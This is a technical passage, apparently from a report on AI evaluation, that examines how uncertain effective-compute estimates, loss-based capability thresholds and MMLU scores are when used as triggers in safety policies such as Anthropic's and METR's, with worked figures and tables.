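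Dividing by k makes this estimate very uncertain. The yearly factor is 4 with k from LLaMA 2 (0.20) and 20 with k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12). Ho and colleagues don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 models gained so much less from compute. They distrust the 0.12 value but had no strong reason to drop it. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The central estimate of the factor rises from 6 to 9 if one follows the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

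| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy, fitted formula | 2.5× | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2.7× | 8.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss on web text, LSTM as reference | 2.1× | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 |

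Part of the jump in the last row is expected. The 2024 estimate deliberately left out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and prompting, whereas benchmark scores include them. Every model that advanced the capability score after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models can do much better on a mathematics test without predicting Wikipedia text any better. The estimates also cover different periods, since the WikiText data end in 2023. However, the newer figure's range, from 1 to 50, is wide enough that it doesn't contradict any of the older ones.

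### From an error in loss to an error in compute

An evaluator who knows a finished model's loss can estimate its effective compute by asking how much compute the reference method would have needed to get there. The curve from the LSTM comparison provides the conversion, C = (A/(L − E))^(1/α). If the evaluator measures a loss that is too high by δ, the inferred compute is too low by a factor of

((L − E + δ) / (L − E))^(1/α)

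For small errors, this is a relative error of about δ/(α(L − E)). Dividing by the small exponent α magnifies the error, and the magnification increases as the loss L approaches its floor E.

Gundlach and colleagues write out the conversion for the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which α is 0.154 and the floor is 1.69:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

A model with a loss of 2.19, half a nat above the floor, has an inferred compute of 4.9 × 10²¹ operations. If the evaluator's measurement is 0.1 nats too high, at 2.29, the inferred compute falls by a factor of 3.3, to 1.5 × 10²¹. If it is 0.1 nats too low, at 2.09, the inferred compute rises by a factor of 4.3, to 2.1 × 10²². A longer stride alone can raise a WikiText loss by nearly 0.1 nats.

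The exponent isn't universal. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for their transformers, with a different tokenizer and different text, and this makes the error larger:

| Loss above the floor | Reading 0.01 nats too high, α = 0.154 | Reading 0.1 nats too high, α = 0.154 | Reading 0.1 nats too high, α = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 nats | 1.02× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.5 nats | 1.04× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
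| 0.5 nats | 1.14× | 3.3× | 7.1× |

The speedrun gives a rough check on these conversions. Cutting its training by 2% raised the loss by 0.0038 nats. At a loss of 3.28, the curve with an exponent of 0.154 predicts a rise of 0.005 nats, and the curve with an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9 predicts 0.003. The observed rise is between the two, but the curves describe model size and training data growing together, while the speedrun changed only the length of training.

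Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they have to estimate it by extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates for web text from 1.68 to 2.01 nats. A model with a loss of 2.2 nats is 0.52 nats above the lowest estimate and 0.19 above the highest. With an exponent of 0.154, measuring that loss 0.1 nats too high makes the inferred compute too low by a factor of three if the floor is 1.68, and by a factor of almost sixteen if it is 2.01. Effective compute depends more on the estimated floor as models improve.

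Poor tuning of the reference method has the same effect as a misread loss. For LSTMs, a 2017 paper had recommended dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. At one model size, Gundlach and colleagues got a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. On their LSTM curve, a difference of 0.6 nats at that level corresponds to about eight times as much compute, which equals the transformer's whole gain at a loss of 5.3. If they had used the recommended dropout, the transformer would have looked far better than it did.

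Comparing two models by the same procedure removes some of the error. Suppose that a new model has four times the effective compute of an old one, whose loss is 0.5 nats above the floor, and that the evaluator's settings add 0.1 nats to both losses. The inferred ratio is then 3.1 instead of 4, or 6.0 if the settings subtract 0.1 nats from both. These errors are still sizeable, but if the settings had affected only one model, the inferred ratio could have been anywhere from about 1 to 25.

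### A fourfold rise as a trigger for new tests

Safety policies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once called for a new evaluation after a fourfold rise in effective compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt, has the developer repeat its full capability evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model evaluated.

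This use of effective compute makes sense. Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, and effective compute, unlike a count of operations, reflects better methods. A trigger can also be fairly crude, because crossing it leads only to more testing. But the template doesn't define effective compute or name a reference method, and a factor of four is small compared with the errors in this section. For a model half a nat above the floor, four times the compute lowers the loss by

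0.5 × (1 − 4^(−0.154)) = 0.096 nats

A laboratory that measured its old model with a short stride and its new one with a long stride could miss the entire change.

Using benchmark scores doesn't remove the uncertainty about effective compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) a capability score of 1.97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a large allowance for reasoning, a score of 2.22. Dividing the difference of 0.25 by k and taking the exponential gives a rise in effective compute of 3.5-fold with LLaMA 2's k, 4.4-fold with the average k and 8-fold with LLaMA 3.1's k. Whether the newer model would have set off a fourfold trigger therefore depends on which family of another company's models is used for the conversion. Some of the difference in scores also comes from the time the model spends reasoning when it answers, which a definition based on training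 might exclude.

If the threshold is a fourfold increase in effective compute, a developer could leave a margin for error by running the evaluation once its best estimate reaches a factor of two. It could also fix the reference method, the text and the curve in advance, so that successive models are at least converted in the same way. Two laboratories would have to agree on all three for "fourfold" to mean the same thing at both.

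The six-month limit in METR's template can be applied without estimating effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improved 2.7-fold a year, effective compute would rise fourfold in about seven months. If they improved 6-fold a year, it would take about five months. A developer on that trend would be due for new tests at about the same time under the fourfold rule as under the six-month rule. If it badly underestimated its effective compute, the time limit would still require new tests within six months of the last evaluation.

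## Pre-training loss as a marker of ability: whether equal loss means equal benchmark scores

Effective compute converts a loss into the compute that a reference method would have needed to reach it. A loss threshold that triggers safeguards instead uses loss as a sign of what a model can do, so it is useful only if models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities. If two models both reach 2.2 nats but only one can answer exam questions, a threshold of 2.2 triggers the same safeguards for both.

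Most research on this question uses the *pre-training loss*, the loss on the kind of text a model learns from in its main training run. Post-training is any later training, such as practice in following instructions or solving problems.

### Different sizes, same text

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested under favourable conditions whether models with equal loss get equal benchmark scores. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and the same architecture, a transformer similar to Meta's LLaMA. Only model size and the amount of text varied. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals during training. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to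 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The twelve tests, half in English and half in Chinese, covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematics.

These experiments measure loss on the training text rather than on held-out text. The difference is probably small, because 93.4% of the documents appear only once, so the model predicts nearly every document before learning from it.

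When Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on the trivia test. When they plotted the same scores against training compute, the models fell on different curves on most tests, so loss was a better guide to ability than compute.

The correlation between loss and score was as strong as −0.996 on the trivia test and on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, meaning that scores rise very steadily as loss falls. Someone setting a threshold also needs to know how many points apart two models with the same loss may score. The correlation doesn't show this, and Du and colleagues don't report it.

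### An ability that appears at 2.2 nats

Scores improved from the start of training on eight of the twelve tests. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam questions from many subjects, where guessing among the four options gets 25%. The other three were C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, a set of math word problems in English, and the Chinese translation of those problems.

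Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Size turned out to be a poor dividing line. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beats GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, for example. Du and colleagues therefore restated the definition in terms of loss:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

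Here η is the loss at which the ability appears, and f rises as the loss L falls. A small model trained on enough text can also reach η, which explains why the required size seemed to differ between model families.

The loss of 2.2 is the closest thing in the research literature to a measured capability threshold in loss, but the figure is uncertain. It rests on three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tests. It also depends on the length of the test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score 0.6 percentage points above chance is significant at the one-sided 95% level. On the 1,346 C-Eval questions that Du and colleagues used, a score must be 1.9 points above chance to be significant. When scores climb gradually, a shorter test therefore makes the ability seem to appear later, at a lower loss.

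The figure of 2.2 nats per token also applies only to one tokenizer and one mixture of text. If the tokens averaged 4 bytes, 2.2 nats would be 0.79 bits per byte, and a model whose tokens averaged 4.5 bytes would reach the same level at 2.48 nats. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on one public text with a correction for vocabulary size. They found a single curve of score against loss for each of two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they compared models only within each family, where the training data is shared.

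Some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly at all. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jump comes from the scoring rule. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the argument into a formula. Suppose that an answer is T tokens long, that every token has to be right, and that the model's loss on each is L nats above the floor. If the tokens are independent,

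accuracy ≈ (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

For a 20-token answer, a loss of 0.4 per token gives an accuracy of 0.03%. Accuracy rises to 1.8% at a loss of 0.2, 14% at 0.1, and 37% at 0.05. The loss improves steadily, but the ability seems to appear suddenly on a graph of accuracy.

This may explain the mathematics problems, which need long answers, but not MMLU, where the model usually only has to give a letter. When Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, the curve was still flat down to a loss of about 2.2. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so a model that always puts full confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although both are guessing. Du and colleagues concluded that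 an improvement down to 0.75 is no sign of ability.

Whatever the cause of the flat stretch, every model with a loss above 2.2 nats scores about 25% on MMLU, so a developer can't use those scores to predict where the rise will begin. To find that point, someone has to train models past it and test them.

### From one loss to another

A rule that covers several companies has to deal with models trained on different text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how losses on different texts are related. They trained 528 models of a single architecture, 88 on each of six datasets, some consisting entirely of code and others containing none. For one model evaluated on two texts, A and B, they found

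L_B ≈ K × (L_A − E_A)^κ + E_B

E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that models of any size trained on the given data could reach on the two texts. K and κ are constants fitted to the measurements. Formulas of this kind still predicted well for models trained with 20 times as much compute as any model used in the fit.

The exponent κ determines how much an improvement on text A helps on text B. If κ is 1, the two losses fall in proportion. If κ is 2, cutting the loss on A from 1.0 to 0.9 nats above its floor lowers the loss on B by 0.19K, but the same-sized cut from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the loss on B by only 0.03K. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw such diminishing returns when they evaluated models trained on English web text on code. On the answers to test questions, κ was often below 1, so later improvements in loss helped more than early ones.

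The floor E_B also depends on the training data. Even an unlimited model trained on web text would predict code worse than a model that had learned from code. So two models with the same loss on one text are likely to have different losses on other texts if their training data differ, and more training won't necessarily close the gap.

### Changing the data, the tokenizer and the design

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture, so they couldn't tell whether a different one would change the relation. To find out, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained models of up to about 420 million parameters with two very different architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a running summary). They used three training datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a version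 of The Pile without copyrighted material. They also varied the tokenizer, model size, context length and optimizer settings, and included published models of up to 20 billion parameters.

For each set-up they fitted a curve relating the loss on general text to the loss on test questions. If a change leaves the curve where it was, models with equal loss on the text still have equal loss on the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how far each change moved the curve by the area between the old curve and the new one, over a range from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Dividing the area by 2 gives the average gap:

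| What changed | Area between the curves | Average gap in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Architecture | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Context length | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Changing the data moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly. A better architecture can reach a given loss with much less compute, but at that loss its test losses are about the same as those of a worse architecture trained on the same text. A threshold stated in loss therefore wouldn't have to be rewritten for every new architecture.

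The areas are rough because no model can reach 0 bits per byte, so part of the range is extrapolated. Some published models with a different tokenizer also lay well off the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use one table of numbers for both input and output tokens, but they left the question for later work. They also point to an unusual training method that gradually increases a model's depth and changes how loss translates into accuracy.

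A more important limitation is that the "test loss" is the loss on the correct answer, not the share of questions answered correctly. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu follows its curve closely on the harder ARC science questions without ever scoring above chance. A model's loss can improve without its score improving if it assigns higher probability to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

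### Two models with the same loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' measurements include a pair of models that shows what can go wrong. Both are Mamba models with 421 million parameters, and both had read about 8 billion tokens, one from The Pile and the other from C4. These are their losses in nats:

| Evaluated on | Trained on The Pile | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu text | 3.32 | 3.31 |
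| C4 text | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| The Pile text | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| HellaSwag, correct answers | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 4.51 | 5.04 |

Both models cross a threshold of 3.35 on FineWeb-Edu. Only the model trained on C4 crosses a threshold of 3.5 on C4, and only the model trained on The Pile crosses that threshold on The Pile. Each model does best on text that resembles its training data, as in the WikiText comparisons. A regulator might try to avoid this by picking a text that neither developer trained on, such as FineWeb-Edu, where the models' losses are practically equal. But the model trained on C4 scores higher on HellaSwag and the one trained on The Pile scores higher on MMLU, and a single loss on FineWeb-Edu could not show both differences.

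The difference nearly disappears when averaged over five tests, with 4.70 for the model trained on The Pile and 4.75 for the other. Loss on neutral text may therefore be a fair guide to general ability but miss large differences in particular abilities. Safety thresholds usually concern particular abilities, such as writing malicious software or giving advice on pathogens.

The example shows differences in loss on the answers, which may not lead to different scores. Models this small would probably score little better than chance on MMLU.

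In the same measurements, models with different architectures sometimes had equal loss on the training text but different loss on a benchmark. A Mamba and a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but on the easier ARC questions the Mamba had a loss of 5.27 and the Llama 5.73. For a smaller pair, both at 2.98 on FineWeb-Edu, the ARC losses were 5.42 for the Mamba and 5.78 for the Llama. When the training text was C4, the Llama models did slightly better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give one checkpoint for each model and no spread between seeds, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, a small average shift in the curves is compatible with sizeable differences on one test.

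### The dispute over predicting scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results for 46 tests. Other researchers had proposed that a score is a linear function of a transformed loss, such as its exponential. If so, a developer could predict a large model's score from small models. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 tests (39%) closely followed such a line. On the rest, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

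They also showed that the choice of evaluation text can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4. When loss was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better. A likely reason is that C4 contains much less code than RedPajama, so models trained on C4 predict code badly for their level of conversational ability. At any given loss on code, they therefore look unusually good on CoQA.

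The trends also depended on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research teams both used, and give three examples where the trends differed. One test of common sense gave a clean curve for one team and an irregular one for the other, which had used fewer answer options. On a yes-or-no reading test, one team's results showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the failures behind the 39% may also come from the choice of models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods could raise the figure.

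Other researchers have found predictable links, but they generally use more information than one average loss on one text, or hold more conditions fixed:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from training compute, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters.
- *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-step route from compute to loss and from loss to score, using the loss on the benchmark's own questions.
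- *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 validation sets to predict benchmark scores accurately.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the average with the losses on individual tokens, because the average may not be enough to predict every test.
- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) agrees that predictions from accuracy alone are often unreliable. Its remedy is to give small models hints, so that even models that score zero without help provide usable measurements.

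Loss also tracks benchmark scores better when the scores are averaged over many tests. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one of the best-known positive results, by Gadre and colleagues, holds only for an average over many carefully chosen tests. Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues' results one by one, and the two teams reached different conclusions partly because one studied the average score and the other studied individual scores.

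Du and colleagues' curve for MMLU is flat and then rises. It counts as irregular in Lourie and colleagues' classification because nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. But if all models trained on the same data follow that curve, equal loss still means equal scores. A threshold needs only this match between models, not a predictable curve, provided that someone has already measured the score at the threshold.

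Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, now assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They checked this with two transformer designs that place a stabilising step at different points in the network. On several easy tests, including the easier ARC questions, both designs followed the same trend between loss and score. The models had at most 268 million parameters, so the check provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in larger models. They also state that changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and ability.

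The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A loss can stand in for a test score within one developer's series of models if the training data don't change, but generally not across developers, because their data differ and are usually secret. Even one developer's data rarely stay the same for long. However, a developer can measure its own link between loss and score from a single training run, which yields many checkpoints, each with a loss and a score. It could then define the threshold as a test score, use the loss as an early warning during training, and repeat the measurement whenever it changes the data.

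### Higher scores at the same loss

Even with fixed data, the link between pre-training loss and benchmark scores holds only for models with the same post-training, working under the same conditions. Post-training rewards a model for something other than predicting text, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem. This can change the model's benchmark scores but not its pre-training loss, which is measured before post-training begins.

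Further training after pre-training can raise benchmark scores substantially. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. This took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

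Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1 at its high reasoning setting:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics set | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, if a model's loss is half a nat above the floor, 10% more pre-training compute would lower it by only 0.007 nats. That is a small fraction of the shift that changing the stride can cause, and is unlikely to raise a score by 45 points. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 is based on GPT-4o, so both the comparison and the compute figure are Epoch AI's best guesses. The comparison also combines the effects of o1's extra training and its longer reasoning before it answers.

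Longer reasoning changes the score even if nobody changes the model. The weights stay the same, so the loss on any fixed text does too. Repeated attempts are the simplest case. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt solves 10% of them with one attempt each and 65% with ten. A second model, with a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, also solves 10% with one attempt each but only 45% with ten. You couldn't tell the two apart from their loss or single-attempt scores. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a program that has to pass a set of tests and harder for an essay. Tools also raise scores. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better with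 them than without.

A threshold in pre-training loss, like one in compute, therefore doesn't account for what developers do after pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Suppose a regulator has found that a dangerous ability appears at half a nat above the floor in models without post-training. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, post-trained models would reach the same ability at 0.64 nats above the floor if the factor is 5, and at 0.79 if it is 20. The regulator would have to raise the threshold by 0.14 to 0.29 nats to catch models with that ability, and revise it again when post-training improves.

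## MMLU: one test, several implementations, different scores

A model's MMLU score depends on the program that runs the test. In 2023, programs that put the same questions to the same model gave scores 15 percentage points apart. This is a problem for a threshold defined as an MMLU score, with loss only as an early warning, because the definition only works if a model has one definite score.

MMLU consists of four-option questions on 57 subjects, including law, history, mathematics and computer science. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The paper reports 14,079 test questions, while Du and colleagues used 14,042, which could change a score by at most about a quarter of a point. Each subject also has five extra example questions, and evaluators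 usually put all five in the prompt, with their answers, before each test question.

### Three ways to score a question

The evaluator has to turn the model's next-token probabilities into an answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an account by the company that hosts most openly available models, compares three programs that did this differently:

- The original code, from the Berkeley team that made MMLU, compares the probabilities of the four letters and picks the highest.
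- HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, lets the model write its answer and checks whether it wrote the right letter.
- The Evaluation Harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, compared the probabilities of the four whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. This was its method as of January 2023.

For the third method, the program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each answer:

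score of an answer = Σ ln p(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over its T tokens

Every further token adds a negative number, so long answers tend to lose. The evaluator can divide the sum by T to compensate.

One of Hugging Face's sample questions is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option B is "only in the presence of insulin". Suppose a model gives the next token a 0.30 probability of being "The", 0.20 of being "A", 0.15 of being "B", and 0.05 each of being "C" or "D". After the letter, it gives the rest of answer A a probability of 0.001 and the rest of answer B a probability of 0.01, because B uses more common words. Answer A has 10 tokens, answer B has 7, and the other two answers are much less likely.

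| Scoring method | What the program compares | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | A 0.20, B 0.15 | A | right |
| Written answer | "The" 0.30, A 0.20 | "The" | wrong |
| Whole answers | A 0.0002, B 0.0015 | B | wrong |
| Whole answers, average per token | A −0.85, B −0.93 | A | right |

These probabilities are invented, but Hugging Face illustrates the same problem. In its example, a model ranks the right letter first among the four but would have written "Zygote" if asked to generate an answer.

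Choosing the letter that matches an answer is a separate skill from knowing the answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested this skill alone in three Chinchilla models, using artificial questions that only require the model to give the letter of the option containing a certain random token. The study worded the end of its prompt carefully because the model otherwise spread its probability over several almost identical tokens for the same letter. A program that checks only one of those tokens would underestimate the probability the model gives that letter.

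Written answers have since become common, partly because companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal its probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used written answers to retest the major models of the time. Scoring written answers adds the problem of finding the letter in the model's reply. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version of the test in Latvian and Giriama, instructs the model to reply with only a letter. If a model replies "The answer is B" anyway, a program that requires an exact match marks it wrong, while one that searches for a letter may mark it right.

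### LLaMA-65B: 49% or 64%

Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to rank openly available models, and used EleutherAI's harness to test them. Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in the company's own paper. In the discussion thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant pointed out that Meta had used prompts it didn't disclose, and another got close to Meta's figure with HELM. Hugging Face then ran all three programs on eight models:

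| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on every model. The harness lowered the scores of the strong models, raised those of the weak ones, and changed the ranking. Falcon-40B overtook both large LLaMA models, and Falcon-7B moved from last place to fifth.

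If a rule had required safeguards for models that score 60% on MMLU, LLaMA-65B would have needed them under two of the programs but missed the threshold by 11 points under the third. A 33% threshold would have reversed the problem, because all eight models reach it with the harness but only five do with the original code. Error bars would not have revealed the discrepancy. With 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and LLaMA-65B's scores from the original code and the harness differ by 14.8 points, or about 36 standard errors.

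A regulator also couldn't have converted one score into the other, because the gap varied by model. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B have similar scores with the original code, but with the harness LLaMA-30B scored 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower. A fault in how this version of the harness handled LLaMA's tokenizer seems to have contributed. The harness prompt also left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options, so we can't tell from Hugging Face's comparison how much of the gap comes from the scoring method alone.

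The three weakest models score 25% to 28% when they have to choose a letter, little better than guessing, but 33% to 35% when the program compares whole answers. The higher scores are too far above chance to be sampling error. They may reflect knowledge that the models can't yet use to choose a letter, or the right answers may be worded in a way that makes them more probable. In either case, the loss at which models first rise above chance on MMLU could depend on the scoring method, which complicates Du and colleagues' search for the loss at which an ability appears.

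Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to retest the models. But in a later forum thread, *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, the user win7785 reported getting 35.6% for LLaMA-7B with the exact version of the code that Hugging Face had named. The leaderboard had shown 38.3%, so the score evidently also depends on things that the code version doesn't determine.

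### From 57 subjects to one percentage

After marking the answers, the evaluator still has to combine the marks into one score. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) tried to reproduce a leaderboard entry by averaging the subject scores, but the result didn't match. Hugging Face replied that it processed the harness's output further before publishing it.

The choice of average matters because the subjects differ greatly in size and difficulty. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models from the old leaderboard, in subjects that have from 91 to 1,534 questions. On most questions in subjects such as high school mathematics, fewer than half of the models answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40% in the largest subject and 62% in each of the others. Its average over all questions is 59.6%, because the largest subject supplies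 11% of them, but its average over the 57 subjects is 61.6%. The model would therefore meet a 60% threshold only if the score were averaged over subjects.

Hugging Face replaced its set of tests in 2024 because models had become too good at the old ones, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places in the new ranking. The new tests included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61% for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard showed 9.57.

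Both numbers are probably right. The new leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero, as CORE does, and with ten options the user's result becomes

(18.61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 9.57%

The two parties had made the same measurement but reported it on different scales. This model would be above a threshold of "15% on MMLU-Pro" on one scale and below it on the other. Rescaling can't explain all the differences in the post, however. The user measured 18.48 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the published score was 25.19, and rescaling doesn't change scores on that test.

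### Prompt wording and answer order

The prompts in HELM and the original code differ only by an added "Question:" and a space. Larger changes in wording can matter more. Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, in over 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the agents often handled technical failures well but could fail when a request was reworded. These were agent tasks, so the effect may differ in size on exam questions.

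Giving every model the same prompt makes the procedure uniform, but it can underestimate the capability of a model that needs different instructions. In 2024, Stanford CRFM used one prompt for all models except Claude, which got its own. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* mentions rumours that major laboratories use custom prompts for important tests of their own models. According to the same article, the developers of open models haven't agreed on a common standard either.

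The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompt to each model when measuring what it can do. That suits a safety threshold, because a prompt that works badly for a model shows little about what the model could do for a user who finds a better one.

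Searching for a better prompt can also inflate the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 200 questions, the model's true success rate is 50%, and the chance errors of the 20 scores are independent. The best score will be about 6.6 points too high on average. Scores on the same questions are partly correlated, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would still favour evaluators who try more prompts.

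The International Network therefore wants evaluators to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a test with 200 questions, that leaves about 50 for the score, and the standard error at a score of 50% doubles from 3.5 to 7.1 points. The guard band from the first section would grow from about 6 points to nearly 12. MMLU is large enough that a quarter of its questions still gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, but many of the harder tests that replaced it are much smaller.

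The order of the options matters because some models tend to pick a certain letter when they can't work out the answer. MMLU's right answers aren't spread evenly across the letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), a study of how sensitive leaderboards are to such details, counts them by subject. In college chemistry, A is right 20 times, B 21 times, C 18 times and D 41 times, so a model that always answers D scores 41%. In 24 of the subjects, which have 3,915 questions in total, always answering D would score 28% and always answering A would score 22%.

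A model that can correctly answer 40% of the chemistry questions and picks D for the rest scores about 65%. If options C and D are swapped in every question, the same model scores about 51%. Asking each question four times, with every option once in each position, gives 55%, the score expected if the model picked evenly among the four options when it couldn't answer. This method removes the effect of the model's preference for a letter, but it requires four times as many queries and doesn't correct for anything else in the prompt.

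### Wrong answer keys

Some questions in any large test have a wrong official answer, and a model that answers them correctly loses points. Let a be the share of questions that the model truly gets right and e the share of wrong entries in the key. If the errors fall at random and the model's own mistakes are spread evenly over the three other options, the measured score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/3

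If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly scores 57.7%, and one that answers 95% correctly scores 90.3%. The drop in score grows with ability, so errors in the key most distort thresholds near the top of the scale. A perfect model would score 95%. A model that scores higher was probably exposed to the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

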